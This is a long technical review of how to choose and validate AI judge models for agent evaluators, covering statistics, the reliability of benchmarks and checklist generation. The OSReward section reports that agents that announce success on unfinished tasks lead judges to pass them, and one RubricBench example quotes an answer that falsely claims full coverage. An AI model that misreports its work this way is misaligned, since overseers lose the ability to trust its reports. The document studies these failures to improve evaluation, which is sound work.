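This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 0.05 level. For judges with true accuracies of 80% and 70%, d is 0.10. If the better judge is right on every item the weaker one gets right, q is also 0.10 and about 75 items are enough. If exactly one judge is right on 20% of items, q is 0.20 and about 155 are needed. If their errors are unrelated, q is 0.38 and nearly 300 are needed. Two judge models inside the same evaluator receive the same prompts and much the same evidence, so they probably share many errors, and 150 items is a sensible number to plan for.

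Those items have to be independent. Baygin and colleagues give a constructed example with 700 measurements from 10 people. An interval that treats all 700 as independent runs from 83% to 88%, but one that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person runs from 68% to 92%. An evaluator's checks on the same task are also related, so the 365 requirements that Zhuge and colleagues graded, which came from 55 tasks, carry less information than 365 unrelated requirements would.

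### Can the published figures all be true?

Because the scores are calculated from whole-number counts, many combinations of percentages are impossible. Fazekas and Kovács (2023) use this to check published scores in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. Given the number of items that truly pass and truly fail, their free Python package, mlscorecheck, tries every possible pair of true positive (TP) and true negative (TN) counts to see whether any pair reproduces all the published rates, allowing for rounding. If none does, either a score is wrong or the experiment wasn't the one described. A calculator is enough to do this for a small study.

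The main table of *Auto-Eval Judge*, which is the source of the gains quoted in its abstract, fails this test. It lists 38 coding tasks, of which 28 should have passed and 10 should have failed. The single-call GPT-4o judge has a recall of 100%, so it must have passed all 28 successes. Its accuracy should therefore be at least 28 out of 38, or 73.7%, even if it got every failure wrong, but the table gives 63.16%. The specificity of 33.33% is also impossible, because 3 out of 10 is 30% and 4 out of 10 is 40%.

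A split of 26 successes and 12 failures fits much better. It reproduces the single-call judge's precision, recall and specificity, and the modular evaluator's accuracy, recall and specificity. But it would make the single-call judge's accuracy 78.95% (30 out of 38), higher than the modular evaluator's 73.68%. It would also make the modular evaluator's precision 75%, not the 92.31% in the table. So the reported gain of 10.52 points on coding tasks depends on a figure that is inconsistent with the stated totals, and the most plausible correction turns the gain into a loss.

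The GAIA half has a milder problem. The paper reports 21 successes and 21 failures. The modular evaluator's accuracy, recall and specificity fit those counts, but its precision should then be 60.87%, not 66.67%. The single-call judge's figures fit only 23 successes and 19 failures. The reported gain of 4.76 points equals two tasks, and the human verdicts used to score the two evaluators seem to differ on at least that many.

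In the appendix, the rates for the three v1d runs match the success counts in the table, apart from Llama's undefined precision. The single-call baseline's rates fit 3 successes on GAIA and 9 on BigCodeBench, but the table states 2 and 8. This affects the comparison with Qwen because the baseline scored 81.81% on the coding tasks by passing everything. If only 8 of the 11 tasks were successes, passing everything would score 72.7%, the same as Qwen.

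The explanation could be innocent, such as typing errors, a rerun of the actor, or human verdicts that someone corrected between runs. Baygin and colleagues also warn that correct averages over several test runs can fail the check if a reader treats them as one run. The published percentages can't establish that the modular evaluator beats a single call, though none of this shows that it is bad. Checking the verdicts themselves would settle the matter quickly.

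### How well would a person have scored?

Because human graders disagree, researchers often collect several ratings of each item, combine them into a median or majority vote, and score the judge model against this pooled label. The resulting agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a single human grader would agree with the same label.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) works this out for three existing sets of software ratings: 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 400 commit messages (notes that explain a change to code) with six, and 124 pieces of code rated for readability by nine. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several raters and graded scales.

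Earlier studies typically compared how well the judge agreed with the pooled label to how well the raters agreed with one another. That comparison favors the judge, because taking the median of six ratings removes much of the individual noise and makes the result easier to match than one person's rating. He et al. gave the human raters the same easier target by comparing each rater's scores with the median of the others' scores.

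| Ratings and judge model | Judge against pooled label | Raters against each other | Held-out rater against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the commit message say what changed? GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Does it say why? GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Does it say why? The 200 most disputed messages, GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Is the code readable? Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

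In the old comparison, GPT-4 did better than people at judging whether a message explains the reason for a change, and Mistral Large did better than people at judging readability. Both scored below a held-out human rater, although the readability gap is small enough to be due to chance. Across all nine comparisons in the study, the judge that did best in the original research scored below the held-out human overall.

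On disputed items, the judge sometimes stayed ahead of a held-out human. For the code summaries that raters disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.41 to 0.45, while the held-out human's was close to zero. A judge can get such a lead without special insight, because He and colleagues selected those summaries on the basis of these particular raters' disagreement, which guarantees that these raters will score badly on them. To check this, they put a human rater in the judge's place and let only the other two raters decide which summaries counted as disputed. The human then had a lead of 0.39 to 0.48, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries.

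He and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all of which now have successors. None consistently improved on the older judges.

For people who need one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. It measures how far a judge's rating is, on average, from each individual human rating, and places that distance on a scale where 0 is a random scorer and 1 is another human:

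HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Cᵢ)

For item i, Dᵢ is the judge's average distance from the raters, Cᵢ is the raters' average distance from each other, and Rᵢ is a random scorer's expected distance from the raters. The weight wᵢ is Rᵢ − Cᵢ, or zero if that is negative. In the worked example, three people rate three items 5, 5, 5; 4, 4, 3; and 1, 3, 5. The weights are 2, 0.67 and 0, so the third item, where the raters disagree most, drops out. A judge that gives 4 to each of the first two items scores 0.60. The measure works poorly when people agree only slightly more than random scorers would. On the readability set, several judges score above 1, but the intervals overlap so widely that the ranking means little.

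These are graded opinions about code, where disagreement is normal. Verdicts on GAIA and BigCodeBench should be less contentious because there are reference answers and software tests, though the "St. Petersburg" example shows that they can still be disputed. Bhonsle and colleagues don't report how often two of their graders agreed, so readers can't tell whether 80% is poor or about as good as a person would do.

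He et al. advise using at least four raters for a useful held-out comparison. With four raters and pass-or-fail verdicts, holding one out leaves three, who always produce a majority. A builder who can't afford four raters for the full set can have them grade a random part of it, and should keep the individual verdicts as well as the majority.

### What to report for each candidate

The left column below lists the minimum a builder should record for each judge model. The right column shows what can be determined from the published figures for Qwen's run on the coding tasks.

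| Figure | Qwen 2.5 on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|
| Exact model and evaluator version | Evaluator v1d; size of the Qwen model not stated |
| Number of items and pass share | 11 tasks, 8 of which truly pass (72.7%) |
| The four counts, plus any items without a verdict | 7 true passes, 2 false passes, 1 false fail, 1 true fail; none missing |
| Recall, with interval | 87.5% (53% to 98%) |
| Specificity, with interval | 33.3% (6% to 79%) |
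| Balanced accuracy and kappa | 60.4% and 0.23 |
| Accuracy, next to that of the best constant answer | 72.7%, against 72.7% for always "pass" |
| Items on which only this candidate, or only its rival, was right | Not published |
| A held-out human's score on the same items | Not published |

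## How open-weight and proprietary judge models compare

Twenty-one tasks are too few to show whether Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o belongs on a shortlist, but researchers have run much larger comparisons. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), an early example, compared grades from 11 models with existing human annotations on more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets. On category labels, such as whether a message is toxic, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B tied at an average kappa of 0.28. On graded scales, GPT-4o led slightly, with an average correlation of 0.50 against 0.44 for the best open-weight model, Mixtral 8x22B.

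The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. The smaller Mixtral 8x7B beat GPT-4o by 0.55 to 0.34 at judging whether sentences are acceptable English, but lost by 0.06 to 0.58 on an adversarial set of instruction-following answers. Someone who tested on only one of these datasets could have concluded either that open-weight judges were better or that they were worse. The models have improved a lot since then, and proprietary ones now hold the top places more clearly, but the two groups still overlap.

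### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison is *Reliability without Validity*, which Norman, Rivera and Hughes published in June 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments, each comparing two answers. The pairs came from three benchmarks that define "better" differently. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labeled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in subjects such as math and coding, labeled by objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer.

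The table gives kappas for six of the judges. Its last two columns, which concern the order of the answers, come from MT-Bench.

| Judge model | Weights | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 | 0.094 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 | 0.004 | 9.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B | Open | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 | 0.037 | 5.2% |
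| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 | 3.5% |

On JudgeBench, the top three models were proprietary (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the next three were open-weight (Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-oss 120B). GPT-5.4 came ninth. On RewardBench, GPT-oss 120B was third, and the top seven judges were within 0.03 of one another.

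A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the published kappas support the 15 in the main text.) This is partly because MT-Bench barely separates the judges. The kappas of Llama in 5th place and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 15th differ by only 0.03 on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench Llama scored 0.283 and Haiku 0.653. GPT-4o, a proprietary model also from 2024, fell from 8th to 18th. Both 2024 models predicted which chatbot answer people would prefer about as well as newer models did, but were much worse at identifying the correct answer.

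Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning, the text that many models generate before answering, for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and limited it to 128 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their configuration table lists no such restriction for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7, although another passage includes MiniMax among the restricted models. These two open-weight models may therefore owe part of their lead over GPT-5.4 to these reasoning settings. A builder who plans to leave reasoning on should rerun the comparison.

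### Ties and chance on MT-Bench

Every judge's raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues blame chance agreement, which they put at about one-third because there are three possible labels: A, B and tie. The arithmetic doesn't work:

(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

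At that rate, correcting for chance should have lowered the score by about 8 points. Chance agreement would have to be about 69% for the correction to reduce 0.849 to 0.511.

Ties probably explain the difference. The raw figure leaves out every pair that the human expert called a tie, while kappa seems to include those pairs. Judge models seldom call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie for only 4.25% of single-turn questions. If people call a fifth of the pairs ties and a judge never does, 85% agreement on the remaining pairs is 68% agreement overall.

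In the original MT-Bench results, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is one-third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49. Including ties therefore accounts for about 19 of the 36 points between 85% and 0.49, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17. This split is approximate, partly because they also counted a verdict as a tie if swapping the order of the answers changed it. Under the same assumption about chance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap also splits almost equally between ties and chance.

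A pass-or-fail evaluator has no ties, so the same agreement percentage can mean a higher kappa than it does on MT-Bench. If half the work deserves to pass and the evaluator passes about half, 85% agreement means a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues give about 0.48 for 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a figure readers could easily misapply to pass-or-fail evaluators. On RewardBench, where each pair has a preferred answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.91, close to the reported 0.898.

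Including ties also affects which judges rank well. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked 6th of 21 on MT-Bench by raw agreement but 13th by kappa, most likely because it rarely called ties where people did. JudgeBench and RewardBench are better guides for a builder who doesn't need ties.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it tends to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far the share of wins for the first position was from one-half. Of the 21 judges, the open-weight Qwen 3 8B had the most bias, at 0.192, followed by the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.125. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as Flash, had the least, at 0.002.

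Answer order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its bias score is low. If the judge wrongly switches to the first answer on some pairs and to the second on others, the errors cancel out in the score. MiniMax M2.7's bias was only 0.020, but 18.1% of its verdicts flipped when the answers swapped places, nearly as many as Qwen 3 8B's 18.9%. Some of MiniMax's flips were probably noise, since its verdicts also varied more than most between identical runs. The flip rate is more useful than the bias score because it includes both order effects and noise.

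The flip rate is also easier to interpret than the bias score. Under the stated formula, the bias score can't exceed half the flip rate unless ties raise the score, but it exceeds that limit for several judges, including Qwen 3 8B. The published bias scores are therefore safer to use as a rough ranking than as exact quantities.

Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study. When it graded the same pairs again in the same order, its verdicts had a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it was making the same mistakes each time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of judges that run on local machines, likewise warns that stable scores from an open judge don't show that it agrees with people.

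The usual remedy for position bias, which Zheng and colleagues describe, is to run every comparison in both orders and declare a winner only if the two verdicts agree. This doubles the number of calls. An evaluator that grades one output at a time has no pair to swap, so its builder can give this column less weight.

### When the judge has the right answer

Whether a judge is open-weight or proprietary seems to matter least when it only has to compare an answer with a reference. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 open-weight and 11 proprietary models on this task. Three people scored each of 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, and each model did the same, given the reference answer.

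A model had to pass two tests. Its scores first had to correlate with the average human score at 0.80 or higher. Correlation ignores systematic harshness, though, because a judge that marks every answer down by the same amount can still correlate perfectly. So Han and colleagues then put the model in a group with the three human graders, calculated kappa for every pair of graders, and compared the model's average with the human average:

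z = (κ_model − μ_human) / σ_human

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between humans. A model within one standard deviation of the mean counted as human-like. A model more than one standard deviation above the mean counted as "super-consistent", meaning it agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Either result put the model in the top tier.

Thirty-six models passed the correlation test, and 27 reached the top tier. By the published list, the top tier included 22 of the 43 open-weight models (51%) and 5 of the 11 proprietary ones (45%). All four super-consistent models were open-weight. Han and colleagues can't tell whether those four were more reliable than people or just less sensitive to the details that people disagree about.

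An even result makes sense for this task because the reference answer supplies knowledge that a weaker model might lack, and the judge doesn't have to search a long log for evidence. It only has to decide whether two short texts mean the same thing, which many models can do. Still, no open-weight model with 8 billion parameters or fewer reached the top tier, and the smallest that did was Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion. Above that size, parameter count was a poor guide to agreement. Llama 3 70B had a higher kappa (0.811) than Llama 3.1 405B (0.790).

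The results also show why it matters which size of Qwen 2.5 Bhonsle and colleagues ran. When the judges had a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.785 and made the top tier. GPT-4o, with 0.728, and Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.532, did not.

The cutoff for the top tier is not very meaningful. The standard deviation comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of human graders. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, even though Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753.

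Newer proprietary models don't always agree more closely with human graders. GPT-5-chat also missed the top tier, with a kappa of 0.720. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) compared four judges' scores of an AI system's work with the majority vote of human annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed best overall, but GPT-5 agreed least on every component, below even the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B from 2024.

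### Grading an agent's run

The gap is wider when a judge must decide from a long record whether an agent finished its task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by agents that operate web browsers, phones and desktop computers. Three people labeled each run, and senior reviewers settled the quarter of cases where the three disagreed. The judges read everything the agent wrote and did, saw its last five screenshots, and returned "success" or "fail".

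The team also selected 284 hard runs, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on. Only 30% of the hard runs succeeded, so a program that always prints "fail" would be about 70% accurate, the same as the best judge. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. In the table, OS-Shepherd-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that the team trained as a judge.

| Judge model | Weights | Accuracy, all runs | Recall, hard runs | Specificity, hard runs | Balanced accuracy, hard runs |
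|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 89.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 89.5% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 87.1% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 85.9% | 83.7% | 42.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 85.8% | 91.9% | 43.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 81.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Open | 74.0% | 97.7% | 2.5% | 50.1% |
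| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | 76.7% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | Open | 86.1% | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |

The average scores support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that affordable open judges trail far behind. Across all runs, the 17 proprietary models had a mean accuracy of 86%, compared with 80% for the 10 general open-weight models. But the best open-weight models were within four points of the leader, and on the hard runs Qwen3.5-397B had higher balanced accuracy than GPT-5.5. It differed from the leading proprietary judges in being more lenient. It passed nearly every hard run that had succeeded, but also more than half of those that had failed.

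Leniency was the most common fault in both groups. Judges wrongly passed runs about three times as often as they wrongly failed them, and in two-thirds of all their errors they accepted an unfinished task. They seem to have relied on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the selection of screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point. An agent that ends by announcing success can therefore lead a judge to pass a run even when the screenshots show that the task is unfinished.

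### A small judge with the right training

OS-Shepherd, a 9-billion-parameter model, shows how far training can fix these problems. Sun and colleagues had strong models judge a separate collection of runs and kept only the runs on which nearly all the judges agreed. They trained OS-Shepherd on 96,600 of these judgments, including the judges' reasoning. They then trained it further on about 3,100 runs, most of them failures that look like successes.

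The model's accuracy on all runs rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, which matches the average for proprietary models. On the hard runs, accuracy rose by 21 points, but balanced accuracy rose by only 6. Much of the 21-point gain came from making a very lenient model stricter, which raises accuracy because 70% of the hard runs are failures. The model caught 58% of the hard failures, up from 14%, but passed only 66% of the hard successes, down from 98%. That could be a good tradeoff for someone who uses the verdicts to train an agent, because a false pass rewards the agent for failing.

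A 35-billion-parameter version trained the same way did about as well on all runs and slightly better on the hard ones. Both also beat the general open-weight models on three benchmarks from other teams, so the training did more than fit them to OSReward. They still depend indirectly on proprietary models, because most of the reasoning they learned to imitate came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge trained for one kind of task may also do poorly on others. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* cites earlier work in which fine-tuned judges did well in particular settings but couldn't replace a strong general model.

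### Letting the judge look for itself

A judge that can inspect the agent's environment doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did. For *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) restored the files, databases and desktops that agents had left behind and gave judges tools to examine them. For research tasks, the judges could search the web. The benchmark has 516 runs from 155 tasks.

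Tools raised the F1 score of the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 from 64.5% to 77.3%, and that of the proprietary GPT-5 mini from 59.0% to 72.4%. With tools, DeepSeek V3.2 beat the proprietary Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score of the 13 models tested without tools, at 75.1%. Shi and colleagues gave tools to only two models because of budget limits, and Gemini 3 Pro might well have regained the lead with the same access.

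More reasoning helped less than tools did. GPT-5 mini scored highest at medium reasoning effort, at 76.0%, and dropped to 73.8% at high effort. DeepSeek V3.2 scored about the same with reasoning on or off.

The F1 scores are a weak basis for ranking the models. The file and database tasks have about as many successes as failures, so a program that always prints "pass" would score about 67% on them. GPT-5 without tools scored lower, at 59% and 63%, but that doesn't mean it was a worse judge than such a program. It may have been too strict, as it was on OSReward's hard runs, where it passed only 43% of the successes. A builder could check this if recall and specificity were reported separately.

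### What the label predicts

Knowing only that a judge model is proprietary, a builder should expect it to be somewhat better. Most of that advantage disappears with a little more information. Averages of the JudgeBench kappas that Norman and colleagues published show how much depends on the release date:

| Released | Open-weight models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | 0.28 (3 models) | 0.49 (7 models) |
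| August 2025 or later | 0.65 (5 models) | 0.69 (6 models) |

The groups are small, and one of the three older open-weight models has only 8 billion parameters, but the difference between old and new models is much larger than the difference between recent open-weight and recent proprietary ones. The OSReward results are also evidence that recency matters more than size. The newer Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate than the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B.

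The best proprietary models still outperform the best open-weight ones on the harder tests. On JudgeBench, the highest kappa was 0.875 for a proprietary model and 0.720 for an open-weight one. Without special training, every open-weight judge detected less than half of OSReward's hard failures. If the evaluator has to detect when an agent claims to have finished but hasn't, the shortlist should include a leading proprietary model. A mid-sized open-weight model may do just as well at comparing short answers with a reference, so the choice there can depend on price or control over versions.

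The model names on a shortlist will need updating. Norman and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in March and April 2026, and soon afterward Sun and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The tests are more useful for deciding what kinds of model to try than for picking specific ones. A shortlist might include a recent large open-weight model, a recent large proprietary model and, where one exists, a small judge trained for the task.

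These scores also measure only verdicts. The judges studied by Norman, Han and Sun and their colleagues received finished material and returned a preference, a score or a pass. In AJ-Bench, the judges with tools gathered their own evidence, but their F1 scores depend only on whether their final labels were right. None of these scores measures how well a model writes a checklist, so a model near the top of every table here could still have the weakness that Bhonsle and colleagues found in Qwen.

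## How to test the checklists separately

A poor checklist can still lead to the right verdict, so a builder has to test a judge model's checklist writing on its own. The builder can compare the model's checklist with one that people wrote for the same task, or give both checklists to the same judge, keep everything else fixed, and see which produces better verdicts. The first test takes less work because it needs no graded outputs, but the second measures the effect on verdicts, which matters more to the builder.

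### Comparing a checklist with a human one

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, define three measures. Suppose people wrote M checks for a task and the model wrote K. H is the number of human checks that match at least one of the model's, and U is the number of the model's checks that match no human check. Then:

recall = H / M

unmatched share = U / K

F1 = 2 × recall × (1 − unmatched share) / (recall + 1 − unmatched share)

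Two checks match only if they test the same specific constraint, so that they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. For example, a general quality check doesn't match a check for Markdown formatting.

For example, in one task that Asgari and colleagues published in full, an agent inspects a fictional company's cloud storage and reports security problems. It should find that anyone on the internet can read the payroll files in the main storage account, and that logging is off there, so nobody can tell who has read them. One of the researchers wrote six checks for these reports, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote eight. The table pairs the checks under the strict rule.

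| Claude Opus 5.5's check, shortened | Matching hand-written check |
|---|---|
| 1. Reports the public payroll files as the most serious finding | Reports the public payroll files |
| 2. Places the files in the right account | Places the files in the right account |
| 3. Doesn't treat a harmless public folder as a significant risk | Treats the harmless folder as expected |
| 4. Doesn't claim that the backup account is exposed | None |
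| 5. Notes that logging is off on both the main and backup accounts | None |
| 6. Notes missing protections against accidental deletion | None |
| 7. Recommends closing public access to the payroll files | None |
| 8. Invents nothing and gives no attack instructions | Claims no exposure that doesn't exist |

Two hand-written checks have no match. One requires the report to mention that logging is off on the main account, and the other forbids unsupported claims about what an attacker could do. Recall is therefore 4/6, or 67%, the unmatched share is 4/8, or 50%, and F1 is 57%.

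Pairing the checks takes some judgment. Check 8 covers more than its partner, so a stricter reader could reject that match. Recall would then fall to 50%, the unmatched share would rise to 62.5%, and F1 would fall to 43%.

An unmatched check may also be valid, but F1 penalizes unmatched checks 4, 5, 6 and 7 equally. Check 4 would catch one of the flawed reports in the test, which invents a leak in the backup account. The other three fail reports that the researchers consider correct.

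Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched share the "hallucination rate", which seems too harsh. They measured it for five published methods of generating checklists:

| Method | F1 | Recall | Unmatched share | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 38.2% | 53.8% | 68.7% | 14.6 |
| OpenRubric | 31.5% | 47.5% | 72.6% | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 28.3% | 40.4% | 76.2% | 13.2 |
| RocketEval | 38.3% | 35.4% | 54.1% | 4.4 |
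| TICK | 24.8% | 26.3% | 74.1% | 6.3 |

In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how necessary individual checks were. It gave the lowest score, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of the model-written checks and 10.1% of the human-written ones. Most of the unmatched checks were therefore probably relevant to the task, though not essential.

Reading thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so a language model usually does the matching, and it makes errors too. RubricBench's matcher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed with human experts on 79% of 200 sampled checks. If about 70% of those checks had no match, as in the full results, a program that always answered "no match" would have agreed with the experts on about 70%.

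The share of unmatched checks also depends on the similarity cutoff for a match. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) scored how similar Qwen3-14B's checks were to those physicians had written for the same medical questions. At a cutoff of 0.2, 55.7% of the model's checks were unmatched, but at 0.1 only 8.7% were. Unmatched shares from different studies are therefore hardly comparable, but a builder can still compare two candidate models' shares using the same matcher and cutoff.

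### Changing only the checklist

RubricBench also tests how much the checklist affects the verdict. Each of its 1,147 items contains a task and two answers, one of which people preferred. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult items from existing collections. In many pairs, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, has neater formatting, or sounds more confident. Two experts separately wrote yes-or-no checks for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most tasks have four to six checks.

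Each judge model then picked the better answer under three conditions: with no checklist, with a checklist it had written itself, and with the human-written one. The prompts and settings stayed the same.

| Judge model | Weights | No checklist | Self-written | Human-written | Gain from human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
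| GPT-4o-mini | Proprietary | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | Proprietary | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Proprietary | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Hosted service | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |

With their own checklists, even the best of these models did only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. With human checklists, all but GPT-4o-mini scored above 82%. Open-weight and proprietary models both write weak checklists. With self-written checklists, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better than GPT-5.1, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than either.

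Newer models still have this problem. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from OSReward's, tested more recent judges on the same pairs. With self-written checklists, the proprietary GPT-5.4 scored 60.3%, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B scored 64.4% and 57.6%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B did better without a checklist.

Judges' scores without a checklist differ between the two studies. GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% in one and 56.1% in the other, presumably because the prompts differed. Scores with human-written checklists differ much less, at 84.7% and 83.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. So it's unclear how much a self-written checklist helps compared with none, but a human-written one clearly helps a lot on these pairs.

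A grader, human or model, who closely follows a bad checklist gets bad results regardless of ability. In a sample of 100 pairs, two human graders chose the better answer 92% of the time with human-written checklists and 61% with checklists written by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54% with the same change.

Extra computation didn't make up the difference. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sample 32 checklists instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed after two rounds of refinement, ending at 58.2%. But it reached 75.4% with just two checks picked at random from each human list.

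The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work, because the benchmark uses pairs chosen to mislead judges. The comparison is also between a model's unaided work and a list that two experts wrote and a third person reviewed.

Even the self-written column reflects two skills, because each model both wrote the checks and applied them. A builder can isolate the writing by having every candidate write checklists for the same tasks and having one model apply them all. Bhonsle and colleagues could have tested their impression of Qwen's checklists this way.

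### An impossible request

One task in RubricBench asks for Java code that converts any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and handles "all the cases". No short program can do that. The human-written checklist requires an answer to admit this, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The model-written checklist requires full coverage. It also requires particular software libraries and a particular programming pattern, though the user asked for neither.

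One answer offered a partial converter and claimed it handled everything. The other explained the problem and proposed a limited version. People preferred the honest answer, but the judge with the model-written checklist rejected it as incomplete and accepted the misleading one.

Human checklists don't eliminate errors either. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the user needed a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but still chose it for its better explanation. In another case, both answers failed a mandatory requirement to name a real NFL quarterback, and the judge counted how many other checks each had passed. When two answers passed every check, a judge made up an extra criterion to separate them. For the same SQL request, apparently with a different pair of answers, a judge favored code that compiled even though its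 conversion logic consisted only of comments.

These are failures in applying the checklist. They explain part of the roughly 15-point gap between the best scores and 100%, and recall and F1 can't measure them.

### How a few bad checks fail most good work

An evaluator that passes work only when every answer is yes can unintentionally become extremely strict. Asgari and colleagues tested this on 72 reports about 12 fictional cloud systems, including the storage example. Of these, 24 were correct, and the other 48 each contained one deliberate flaw: a missing finding, an invented one, a finding in the wrong place, or an exaggerated impact.

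The hand-written checklists passed 95.8% of the correct reports. Claude Opus 5.5's checklists, with 12 checks each, passed 4.2%. Both kinds caught every flawed report. Changing the judge model barely affected these results. With Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 as judges, the pass rate for correct reports stayed between 95.8% and 100% with the hand-written lists and between 0% and 4.2% with the generated ones. All three judges come from one company, so the test can't show whether an open-weight judge would agree as closely.

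Most of the harmful checks required something that wasn't part of the task, such as a recommendation to close public access. Opus was only partly responsible, because its prompt described the task without stating that recommendations were optional, whereas the human author knew both the standard and the planted flaws. The prompt also required exactly 12 checks, which encourages padding. But a second set with 4 to 10 checks per system passed only 5.6% of correct reports in a larger test, so the number of checks wasn't the main cause. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when a builder doesn't state the standard than of how well Opus can write checks.

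The arithmetic is unforgiving even when each check is nearly right. If check j wrongly fails a share fⱼ of correct work, and the errors are independent, then

share of correct work that passes = (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_k)

If an output must pass ten checks, and each check independently fails 5% of correct work, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct work passes. Someone inspecting any one check alone would see little wrong with it. The loss is smaller if the checks wrongly fail the same outputs.

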